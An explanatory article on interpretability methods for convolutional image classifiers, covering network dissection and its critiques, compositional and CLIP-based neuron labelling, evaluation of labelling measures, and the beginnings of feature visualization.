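# Concept Activation Vectors, Network Dissection and Circuits in Convolutional Vision Networks

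## Units, directions and residual streams

An image classifier is a neural network that scores a photograph against a fixed set of categories, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Its programmers write the procedure it uses to learn from labelled photographs, but they don't write detectors for fur or wheels. The network may learn such detectors, but nothing inside it labels them. Anyone can print out the network's millions of numbers, but it is hard to know what they stand for.

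Between 2017 and 2021, researchers developed four methods for finding human concepts among those numbers: network dissection, feature visualization, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) and the study of circuits. They worked mainly on convolutional networks, then the standard design for vision. Much of the field has since moved to transformers, the design behind language models, and the two designs store information somewhat differently.

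### A convolutional layer

A convolutional layer looks for the same small pattern everywhere in an image. The pattern is a filter, a little grid of numbers known as weights. Take a grey image of four rows and five columns, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and a filter two pixels high and two wide:

```
image             filter
0  0  0  0  0     -1  1
0  0  1  1  0     -1  1
0  0  1  1  0
0  0  1  1  0
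```

The layer lays the filter over the top left corner, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the four products. It then shifts the filter one pixel to the right and does the same again, and so on along every row. The sums form a new grid. A function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then sets every negative number to zero and leaves the rest alone:

```
before ReLU       after ReLU
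0  1  0 -1        0  1  0  0
0  2  0 -2        0  2  0  0
0  2  0 -2        0  2  0  0
```

This filter detects only vertical edges that are dark on the left and light on the right. The opposite edge gives −2, which the ReLU sets to 0. The grid on the right is the filter's activation map.

A real layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, each with its own map. From the second layer on, each filter takes all the maps of the layer below as input. A second-layer filter can therefore respond to a combination of edges, and filters in later layers can respond to combinations of those combinations. A filter and its map together form a channel, also called a unit or a neuron. A unit's activation is the number it outputs at one position for one image.

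### ImageNet and InceptionV1

Most of the networks discussed here were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the nouns of WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a hierarchy. ImageNet held over 3 million images when it was introduced in 2009, when the usual datasets, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), held tens of thousands. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), reports that it had grown to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. "Trained on ImageNet" nearly always refers to a smaller subset with 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images and a single label per photograph, which those researchers used for their yearly competition.

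The thousand categories are an odd selection. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118 breeds of dog among them and only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). We should therefore expect a network trained on these categories to have many features related to dogs.

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, won the classification contest in 2014. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes its 22 layers with learned weights, most of them grouped into nine modules. Each module applies filters of different sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5) to the same input in parallel and stacks all their maps into one output. The module that interpretability researchers call mixed3b produces 480 maps of 28 by 28 positions. A ReLU follows every convolution. The network averages each of the last module's 1,024 maps to one number, and a final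 set of weights turns those numbers into a score for each category.

The contest counted an answer as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. The winning entry had an error of 6.67%, but it averaged the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each image. A single network given one crop had an error of 10.07%, which is closer to the error of the single copy a researcher would study.

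### Units as axes

At each position in mixed3b, the network has 480 activations. They form a vector in a 480-dimensional space, where each unit is one axis.

Suppose a layer has two units, and image A gives the activations (3, 1) while image B gives (1, 3). A scores higher than B on the first unit, 3 to 1. The units can also be combined. With a weight of 0.6 on the first unit and 0.8 on the second, A scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and B scores higher, at 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0. A weighted mix of this kind is a direction, and a single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. A layer with a fixed number of units therefore has an unlimited number of directions.

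A researcher can find "fur" by checking units one at a time if the network represents it along a single unit's axis. If the network represents it along a direction that combines several units, this search will find units that respond a little to fur and a little to other things, and the researcher will need another way to find the right direction among infinitely many.

### Are single units special?

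Two papers published a year apart reached conclusions that seemed to conflict. In the first, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues examined the then-common practice of interpreting a unit by finding the images that activate it most and looking for what they share. They applied this method to single units and to random directions in two networks, one trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. In the digit network, the top images for one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs looked as coherent for random directions as for units. They concluded that the unit axes are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that meaning resides in the activation space as a whole.

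The paper's evidence for this is rows of top images, which readers must judge for themselves. It gives no score, no count of how many directions passed or failed, and no ratings from outside judges. The images in a row may also look alike simply because a trained network tends to give similar images similar activations. Whichever image lies furthest along a direction, similar images will then lie far along it too. A coherent row of top images is therefore weak evidence about a random direction, and no stronger evidence about a unit.

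In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained the same architecture twice, once on ImageNet's objects and once on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The second network received no object labels. To see what it relied on, they repeatedly removed the piece of a photograph that mattered least to the scene's score, until the network no longer classified the scene correctly. The bed remained in 87% of the bedroom photographs reduced this way.

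For each unit, they then took the images that activated it most, covered small patches in turn (about 5,000 altered copies per image) and recorded where this changed the activation. This gave the size of the region the unit responded to. In the last convolutional layer, the region averaged 72 pixels across, compared with the 195 that the architecture allows. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw each unit's top 60 images, cut down to the active regions. They named the common theme in their own words, struck out images that did not fit, and placed the theme on a scale from simple colours to whole scenes. Wrong images were deliberately included to detect workers who were not paying attention. In each layer, about 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images.

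Of the 256 units in the scene network's last convolutional layer, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each of the six preferring a different type of lamp. The corresponding layer of the ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs. Going beyond top images, Zhou and colleagues also ran the scene network on photographs whose objects other people had already outlined, and many units' active regions matched the outlines well. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared in photographs (0.54). However, 115 of the 256 units detected no object, and Zhou and colleagues allowed that the network might also rely partly on textures or parts.

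The two papers contradict each other less than it first appears. Zhou's group found that many units are interpretable, while Szegedy's group had found that random directions are as interpretable as units. These findings could both be true if nearly every direction in a trained network is interpretable. Settling the question required applying the same measure to units and random directions, but Zhou's group never tested a random direction. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) framed the disagreement as two rival hypotheses and tested them by rotating a layer's axes, and the result favoured units over random directions.

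### Why an axis might be preferred

The ReLU gives a reason to expect such a result. If two units have the values (3, −1), the ReLU turns them into (3, 0). Along two diagonal axes, one for the sum of the units and one for their difference, the original point has coordinates of roughly 1.4 and 2.8. Both are positive, so a ReLU applied along those axes would change nothing. The ReLU's effect therefore depends on the axes it is applied along, and the network's designers fixed those axes when they applied it to each unit separately.

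Training may therefore favor placing a concept such as fur on an axis, because the ReLU can then cut off faint evidence of fur without affecting anything else. Researchers call a set of axes with this kind of advantage a preferred or privileged basis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) caution in *Toy Models of Superposition* that an activation function makes the axes special and may encourage concepts to line up with them, but does not guarantee that they will. A network with more concepts to store than units can give them overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition.

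### The residual stream

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. The vector starts as a stored code for the token, and each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, while MLP layers work on each token separately. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the vector into scores for the next token.

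Addition treats all directions alike. If the stream holds (2, 0) and a layer adds (−0.5, −1), the stream then holds (1.5, −1), and no function sets the −1 to zero. Layers also read and write through weights that can mix the coordinates in any way. Rotating the whole stream, and every layer's reading and writing weights to match, would therefore change the numbers in each coordinate but leave the model's behavior exactly the same. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues conclude that the stream has no privileged basis and that it makes little sense to look for "neurons" in it. A method that labels units one at a time therefore has no natural units to label there, though a method that can handle any direction can still be applied.

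Transformers have units too. Their MLP layers apply an activation function to each neuron separately, much as a convolutional layer does, so the argument from the ReLU also applies to them. It is therefore too simple to say that vision networks have meaningful axes and transformers do not.

Some convolutional networks also have residual connections. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, a convolutional network in which each block adds its output F(x) to its input x, channel by channel, to give y = F(x) + x. A ResNet therefore keeps a running total, as a transformer does, but unlike a transformer it applies a ReLU to the total itself after each addition, one channel at a time. The relevant question for any vector inside a network is therefore whether some function acts on its coordinates separately, and the answer does not depend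 on whether the network processes images or text.

In theory, the axes of a transformer's residual stream are arbitrary, but this is less true of trained models. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) confirmed in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that a few dozen of a small model's 1,280 stream coordinates take on extreme values, and tentatively attributed them to the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. These values show that the axes are not arbitrary, but they don't show whether the coordinates represent anything a person could name.

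### Four methods

Network dissection compares the regions where a unit is most active with regions that people have outlined and named, and gives the unit the name whose regions overlap best with its own. Feature visualization starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen unit or direction responds strongly. TCAV learns a direction from examples of a concept, such as stripes, and measures the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction would raise the class score. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out the circuits programme, which uses the weights between units to work out how a network builds one feature from earlier ones.

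The discussion below covers how well these methods worked, especially in tests that could have shown them to be wrong, and what their limits foretold about the tools now used on transformers. These tools are probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations; steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to the activations to change behaviour; and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. A limit counts as a prediction only if someone described it in writing before 2021, so resemblances noticed afterwards are excluded.

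## Matching single units to labelled images: network dissection

In the 2014 study of scene networks, paid workers named each unit. This is slow for a network with thousands of units, and two people may name the same unit differently. Bau and colleagues replaced the workers with a fixed test that compares a unit's most active regions with outlines people had already drawn.

### The labelled images

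For the outlines, Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one called Broden ("Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset"). It has over 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts: 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. (The figures add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one category.) Most labels apply to individual pixels, but a scene or texture label covers a whole image. A program gave every pixel one of the eleven colour names.

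A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues dropped any concept with fewer than ten images, but coverage is still uneven. On average, a colour appears in 59,250 images, an object in 491 and a scene in 38.

### From activation map to label

The method first sets a threshold for when each unit counts as "most active". It collects the unit's activations at every position of every Broden image and finds the value that only the top 0.5% exceed. In a layer with 14 by 14 maps, each image has 196 positions, so about one position per image exceeds the threshold on average. A specialised unit will exceed it at many positions in a few images and at none in the rest. Because each unit has its own threshold, the method can compare units with generally weak activations on equal terms with strong ones.

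A 14 by 14 map is far coarser than a human-drawn outline, so the method enlarges the map to the resolution of the outlines, filling in the new pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours. The pixels in the enlarged map that exceed the threshold form the unit's mask.

The next step compares the mask with every concept, using intersection over union (IoU). For a unit k and a concept c:

```
            pixels in both the mask of k and the outline of c
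IoU(k,c) =  --------------------------------------------------
            pixels in the mask of k, the outline of c, or both
```

The method sums the numerator and denominator separately over the whole dataset, then divides once. It leaves out images that have no labels in the relevant category. For example, images from a texture collection have no object outlines, so they are left out when the category is objects.

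If a unit's highest IoU is above 0.04, Bau and colleagues call it a detector for that concept. Suppose that over the whole dataset a unit's mask covers 400 pixels, the concept covers 1,000, and they share 60:

```
union = 400 + 1,000 - 60 = 1,340
IoU   = 60 / 1,340       = 0.045
```

This unit counts as a detector, although only 15% of its mask lies on the concept and the mask covers only 6% of the concept. The cut-off is therefore generous, and "detector" is a strong word for units like this one. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes the number of detectors in each network but not the networks' ranking. The best units score far higher. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer account of the same project, describes bus and aeroplane units with an IoU above 0.25.

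There is some justification for a low cut-off, because each mask covers only about 0.5% of the dataset. If a colour covers 10% of all pixels, a mask's IoU with it can't exceed about 0.05, even if every pixel of the mask has that colour. The same IoU can therefore mean a nearly perfect match for a widespread concept and a poor match for a rare one.

Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector in the layer. If six units all detect lamps, together they add one to this number.

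### Checking the labels against human judgment

Bau and colleagues tested the labels on an AlexNet trained to recognise places. People had already written phrases for its units, and Bau and colleagues kept only the units whose phrases other raters accepted, which they called interpretable. Raters then saw a phrase and 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether the phrase described most of those regions. They did not know whether the phrase came from a person or from network dissection.

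| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrase accepted | Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages cover only the interpretable units. At conv5, 71% of 194 is about 138 units, slightly more than half of the layer. The corresponding figure at conv1 is about 21 of 96 units. The first layer mostly responds to simple patterns, and Broden has few labels for these beyond its colours and textures. Even at conv5, according to Zhou and colleagues, raters accepted only 39% of the dissection labels for texture units, compared with 96% of the human phrases. For object units, the figures were 75% and 90%.

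Some of the disagreements are easy to understand. For example, network dissection labelled one conv4 unit "crosswalk", while a person labelled it "horizontal lines". A crosswalk consists of parallel lines, and of the two concepts, Broden includes only the crosswalk.

In this check, raters saw only the regions where the unit was most active, so they could not tell whether it failed to respond to other examples of the same concept. They would therefore accept the label "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

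### Rotating the axes

Because the score applies to any direction, Bau and colleagues could test whether units match concepts better than other directions do. They multiplied the activations of the 256 units in conv5 of the same AlexNet by a random rotation matrix Q. This gave 256 new directions at right angles to one another, each a random mixture of all the units. They then ran the whole procedure on the new directions as if they were units.

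The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. If meaningful directions were everywhere, it should have matched about as many concepts, though perhaps different ones. Bau and colleagues also tried smaller rotations, and the number of unique detectors fell steadily as the rotation increased.

The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can undo it by multiplying by the transpose of Q, and the network then gives exactly the same answers as before. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn directly from rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3%, reset the upper layers and trained them again. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. A network can therefore classify about as well with far fewer units that match a human word, so its accuracy doesn't show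 how interpretable its units are. Ten further random rotations of networks trained on places and on ImageNet reduced the number of detectors each time, with the larger drop in the places network, which had more detectors before rotation.

This is good evidence for a preferred basis in that layer, because the comparison used the same test for units and random directions. It also helps explain why Szegedy's group had seen no difference. Zhou and colleagues show a random direction whose top images look like a consistent set of heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than the best head unit's.

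However, the experiment compared units only with random directions, so a carefully chosen direction might still match a concept better than any unit does.

### What changes the number of detectors

Bau and colleagues also compared networks, mostly in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on places had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a kitchen involves recognising several objects. Within a network, most detectors in the early layers responded to colours and textures, while object and part detectors appeared mainly in the later layers.

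The ranking of architectures depends partly on layer size, because a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. Zhou and colleagues list this among the biases of their method. When they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG ranked first.

The training task strongly affected which concepts the units detected. Networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as reordering the shuffled pieces of an image or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour units, which makes sense, since its input had no colour.

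Zhou and colleagues also followed individual units through training. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. Two units detected roads before they became detectors of cars and aeroplanes. When a network trained on ImageNet was then trained on places, 139 of its 256 conv5 units kept their concept. One of the units that changed switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. The old and new concepts often shared a colour or texture, so a unit's label may change even when the pattern it responds to changes little.

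Widening the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units produced many more unique detectors, with almost the same accuracy. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have reached its limit for separating concepts, or that the task may not need more concepts. Broden's vocabulary could also partly explain this, since a new unit can add to the count only if it matches a concept on the list.

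Batch normalization speeds up training by rescaling each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread. An AlexNet trained with it had far fewer detectors than one trained without it, although it was slightly more accurate (50.5% against 50.0%). Bau and colleagues guess that once all units have a similar scale, training can more easily rotate the layer's axes, with much the same effect as their random rotation, but they did not test this. It also can't be the full explanation, because ResNets use batch normalization throughout and still came top of the ranking, so the result is best read as a finding about AlexNet.

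### What the overlap misses

A unit that network dissection leaves unlabelled may still detect something meaningful. The method can match units only to concepts labelled in Broden. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of something a unit might detect without getting a label. A unit can also be too specific to get a label. For example, a unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would overlap with a small fraction of the "chair" pixels and fall below the cut-off.

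The method also ignores everything below the top 0.5% of activations. Zhou and colleagues loosened this threshold for two units, one sensitive to paintings and the other to horses, and eventually the best label for both became "brown". They argue that the strict threshold brings out what is distinctive about each unit. That is reasonable for naming a unit, but later layers also receive the weaker activations.

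Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined how units with high IoU scores respond to whole images. They took the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" in each of three networks and looked at its activations on ImageNet photographs, which include school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. Bus photographs produced higher activations on average, but these overlapped heavily with the activations for other photographs. Buses made up less than 75% of the 60 most activating images for each of the three units, so none met the standard that the 2014 study had used for an object detector. For at least one unit, the top 60 contained no buses.

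Gale and colleagues also studied a unit in one of AlexNet's later layers that would easily pass the 2014 standard, since 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed monarch butterflies. But of the 1,241 ImageNet photographs of monarchs that the network classified correctly, 72 left the unit at exactly zero. If the threshold is low enough to catch most monarchs, more than 99% of the photographs above it show something else. This is partly because fewer than one photograph in 500 shows a monarch, so even a fairly selective unit would have many more false alarms than hits. Still, the unit can't detect butterflies on its own.

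Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, though they admit that this partly depends on how strictly "detector" is defined. Their bus test also differs from IoU, which measures whether a unit's activity falls in the right place. It is safer to say that a high-scoring unit's strongest activations fall on buses more often than chance would predict.

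None of these measurements shows whether the network uses the unit. A unit could match "bus" closely and have no effect on any answer. Testing this requires changing the unit's activation, for example by setting it to zero. For units just before the final scores, the weights also give some evidence. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier of human activities on such units and multiplied each unit's activation by its weight for the predicted activity. They found that units for person, tree, river and water contributed to a prediction of "fishing". The classifier mistook a photograph of gardening for cutting vegetables, and a table unit had responded to the ground in that photograph.

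### Labels that combine concepts

A unit that matches no single concept well may respond to a group of concepts that Broden lists separately. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore allowed labels such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They kept the masks and IoU score of network dissection and searched for the formula with the highest IoU. The search takes the ten best single concepts, extends each with one more concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas contain ten concepts.

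They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on places. The mean IoU was 0.059 for single concepts, which is not far above Bau's cut-off, and rose to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Network dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The long formula for that unit combined bullrings with tennis courts, baseball fields, volleyball courts and other pitches, excluded football fields, and reached 0.17. The unit responds to sports grounds in general, for which "bullring" was the closest single concept.

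Part of the increase arises because a search that allows longer formulas also includes the short ones, so the score can only stay the same or go up, even for a unit with no clear meaning. Mu and Andreas therefore read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units themselves. They judged that 69% described a meaningful combination and that 31% mixed at least some unrelated concepts, which makes those units polysemantic. Some of the meaningful formulas combined words with no obvious link, but the images shared a visual feature. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described vertical rails, which have no label in Broden.

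Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to make predictions they could test. One unit that contributed strongly to the score for "swimming hole" responded to water that was not blue. When they turned the water in a photograph blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto". Several other networks made the same mistake, so it probably comes from the photographs they all trained on. A successful prediction is better evidence than a high IoU, because it could have failed. But the tests used only a few hand-picked images, and Mu and Andreas warn against taking a formula as proof that a unit causes a decision.

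Later work improved on the search and the masks. Keeping only ten candidates at each step may discard the start of the best formula. According to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), checking every formula in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, so nobody knew whether the published labels were the best. The paper presents a method for finding labels that are guaranteed to be optimal. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide a unit's activations into several ranges and find a formula for each, so they also explain activations below the top 0.5%, which the earlier method ignored. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces human outlines with masks drawn by a model, so researchers can add concepts to the list.

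### Concepts spread over several units

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) started from a concept rather than a unit and asked how many units it takes to find it. They mainly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each of the 682 Broden concepts with outlines, they assigned every unit in a layer a value at each position, 1 if its activation was above the usual 0.5% threshold and 0 otherwise. They then learned a weight for each unit so that the weighted sum of these values would reproduce the outline. The weights form a direction in the layer. Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights and chose the best single unit for comparison on one part of Broden, then measured IoU for both on another.

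At conv5, the combination matched or beat the best single unit for 75.7% of the concepts. In the easier task of deciding whether a concept was anywhere in the image, it did so for 88.1%. Even for plain colours, combinations sometimes scored four times as high as the best unit. Most of the failures in the second task involved concepts with very few example images, so there was probably too little data to learn the weights well.

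Performance at outlining objects peaked with about 16 of the 256 units, and at outlining parts and materials with about eight. Deciding whether a concept was present took around 50 units for most categories. Some units were the best single match for more than 20 concepts, while others were the best match for none.

Fong and Vedaldi also scored each image separately, which the dataset-wide IoU does not do. The best single unit for dogs scored exactly zero on many photographs of dogs, often because its activation never reached the threshold. These misses are hidden when one looks only at the images that activate the unit most. The learned combination of units gave sensible outlines for most of the dog photographs they sampled, including some on which it scored poorly.

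This result is compatible with the rotation experiment. Units match concepts better than random directions do, but a direction learned for a particular concept usually matches it better than any unit does.

Net2Vec also changes how Bau's comparison between networks should be read. Combining units improved scores by a factor of two to four in networks trained with human labels, and by a factor of five to six in networks trained without them. Network dissection had found few object detectors in the second group, but those networks may have encoded more about objects than the count suggested, with the information spread over more units. The number of unique detectors measures how concepts line up with single units, and is a poor measure of what a network has learned.

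### Labels without outlines

Drawing outlines takes a lot of work and fixes the list of concepts in advance. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaces the outlines with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions to estimate how well a text fits an image. The method needs a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, usually the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP scores every image against every word. The method records a unit's average activation on each image and picks the word whose scores best fit those activations. In the version that worked best, only the 100 images that activate the unit most affect the choice.

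Oikarinen and Weng compared the methods on a network's output units, whose correct names are known because each unit stands for a category. In a ResNet trained on places, 267 of the 365 categories also appeared in Broden. CLIP-Dissect gave exactly the right name to 58.05% of the units for these categories and network dissection to 43.82%, although only network dissection used the human-drawn outlines. Output units are unusual, however, because training forces each of them to stand for one named category. Hidden units have no official names to compare with, so raters judged the labels of 500 randomly chosen units and found the CLIP-Dissect label a good match 65.5% of the time.

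Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP-Dissect to label the output units of an ImageNet network, using a set of small photographs that contained no dogs. It still gave the right breed to 46 of the 118 dog units, because the units and CLIP responded similarly to images that faintly resembled the breeds. Network dissection would have given every dog breed an IoU of zero.

CLIP-Dissect ignores where in the image a unit is active, which makes low-level patterns harder to identify. It also works only for concepts that CLIP handles well. An error can come from the unit, the word list or CLIP, and the label alone doesn't show which.

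### Testing the tests

By 2025 there were many labelling methods, and their inventors used different measures to show that they worked. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 of these measures. They start with a unit that responds only to pets. Given six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the unit is active on the first three. If the measure is the share of the activating images that fit the label, "pet" and "animal" both score 1. If it is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit, "pet", "dog" and "cat" all score 1. With IoU, only "pet" scores 1, while "dog" scores 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33.

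Oikarinen and colleagues use two checks to test measures of how well a label fits a unit. The first takes a correct label and removes it from a random half of the images it applies to, which simulates a label that is too narrow. The second adds the label to random other images until it applies to twice as many, which simulates a label that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures passed, among them IoU and ordinary correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues treat passing as a minimum requirement, not proof that a measure is good.

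The results support network dissection's score, IoU, more than the check that Bau and colleagues used to validate it. They asked people whether a label fits a unit's top images. This is the first measure in the pets example, and it never fell when the label became too broad. The 71% at conv5 therefore shows that the labels fit the images where the unit is most active, but it shows little about whether they are too general. IoU passed both checks but was not the best of the five measures. Correlation separated right labels from wrong ones more reliably on units whose function was known, probably because it uses the full range of activations, while IoU only uses a threshold.

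Most of the measures that failed did so on rare concepts. If a unit is active on one image in a thousand, doubling the number of images its label covers barely changes the number of correct predictions. This matters for sparse autoencoders because their training encourages each feature to be active rarely.

### Automatic labelling in 2026

The newest methods let a language model suggest the labels. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a list of concepts with the unit's average response to each, and the model proposes a new one. An image generator makes five pictures of the new concept, the vision network processes them, and the concept is added to the list with the unit's average response. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general term, the concept with the strongest response becomes the label. One unit began with "pool table" and "dumbbell"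 and ended with "weightlifting". For about a quarter of the units, the final label was not in the starting vocabulary.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested 100 units in each of six networks, using the benchmark from *CoSy* (2024), which generates pictures of a label and compares the unit's response to them with its response to other images. With their method's labels, the generated picture produced the stronger response about 95% of the time on average, compared with 84% for CLIP-Dissect. They note that this measure fails at least one of the 2025 checks. The benchmark also used the same image generator as their method. They therefore added a correlation test on real images, in which another vision-language model judged how well each image fits the label. Their method again came first overall, but its average correlation was only 0.047. The judging model may account for some of that weakness.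 Even so, a label can predict very well which generated pictures excite a unit but predict poorly how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

The researchers also edited photographs to remove the labelled object. When they removed a volcano, the activation of a "volcano" unit dropped almost to zero. This tests what activates the unit more directly than an overlap score can, though the editing sometimes failed to remove the object or left marks that could have changed the response.

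*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) argues that earlier labelling methods cannot show whether a unit encodes the concept they assign to it, and treats each label as a hypothesis to test. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) adds contrasting examples to the images a model uses to write each label, and applies this to ResNet channels and to sparse autoencoder features in CLIP.

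## Feature visualization: optimised images and what people learn from them

Feature visualization produces an image that makes a unit respond strongly, and a person then has to interpret the image. It doesn't assign names, whereas network dissection can only name a unit from its list, and newer labelling methods depend on what CLIP or a language model has learned. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues proposed the idea in 2009. Most of the studies below test the version that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert developed on InceptionV1 in *Feature Visualization* (2017).

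### Optimising an image

Training changes a network's weights while the images stay fixed. In feature visualization, the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The image starts as random noise. At each step, a program calculates how much the unit's activation would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. These numbers form the gradient. The program then changes every pixel a little in whichever direction raises the activation, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the rule as:

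```
x  <-  x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x
```

Here x is the image, f(x) is the unit's activation and η sets the size of the step.

Take the edge filter described earlier, which has weights of −1 on the left and 1 on the right, and a small patch of grey noise. With a step size of 0.1, the patch changes like this:

```
              start        after 1 step    after 5 steps
image         0.5  0.6     0.4  0.7        0  1
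              0.4  0.5     0.3  0.6        0  1

activation    0.2          0.6             2
```

For a single filter, the gradient is the filter's weights. Each step therefore darkens the left pixels by 0.1 and lightens the right pixels by 0.1, until they reach black and white and the noise has become the edge that the filter detects. In later layers the gradient depends on the current image, so the program has to recalculate it at every step. The program may also stop at an image that no small change can improve, even though a very different image would activate the unit more.

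The same procedure works for anything the program can calculate from the activations. Olah and colleagues mostly maximised a unit's average activation over all positions, but they also made images for single positions, whole layers and categories. For a category, they maximised its score before the network converted the scores into probabilities. The easiest way to raise the probability of "tabby cat" is often to make the other categories less likely, which doesn't require the image to show a cat. They add that probabilities may simply be harder to optimise.

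### Why the result is noise

Without further constraints, this procedure produces an image full of fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but contains nothing a person can recognise. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and the program can raise the activation by changing all of them slightly in a pattern that no photograph contains. Olah and colleagues relate these patterns to adversarial examples, images altered almost invisibly to make a network misclassify them.

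The network's architecture also contributes to the noise. Some layers move their filters two pixels at a time. If the filter is three pixels wide, every second pixel falls under two filter positions and the others fall under one. Pixels under two positions affect the activation by more routes and tend to have larger gradients, so a checkerboard pattern appears in the image. Pooling layers, which summarise small blocks of activations, have a similar effect. Olah and colleagues thought this was an important part of the explanation but did not claim to understand the noise fully.

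### Keeping the image legible

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the activation and maximise f(x) − λR(x), where R measures how noisy the image is and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is much larger for a fine checkerboard than for a smooth surface. Sharp edges also add to the total, so the penalty discourages real edges along with noise. Blurring the image at every step has the same drawback.

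Another remedy is to transform the image randomly before each step. Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A noise pattern that depends on exactly how the pixels line up with the filters stops working after a small shift. An eye remains recognisable after the same shift, so changes that draw an eye add up over many steps, while noise tends to cancel out.

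With the Fourier parameterisation, the program adjusts waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to stripes one pixel wide, and in photographs the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones. The program scales its adjustments to each wave by that wave's usual strength, so a step of a given size alters broad shapes more than fine grain. Olah and colleagues treated colour in a similar way, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. The program can still produce every possible image, and the same image still scores best, but the search takes a different path. The researchers could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads to different images. It did seem to reduce noise when all other constraints were switched off.

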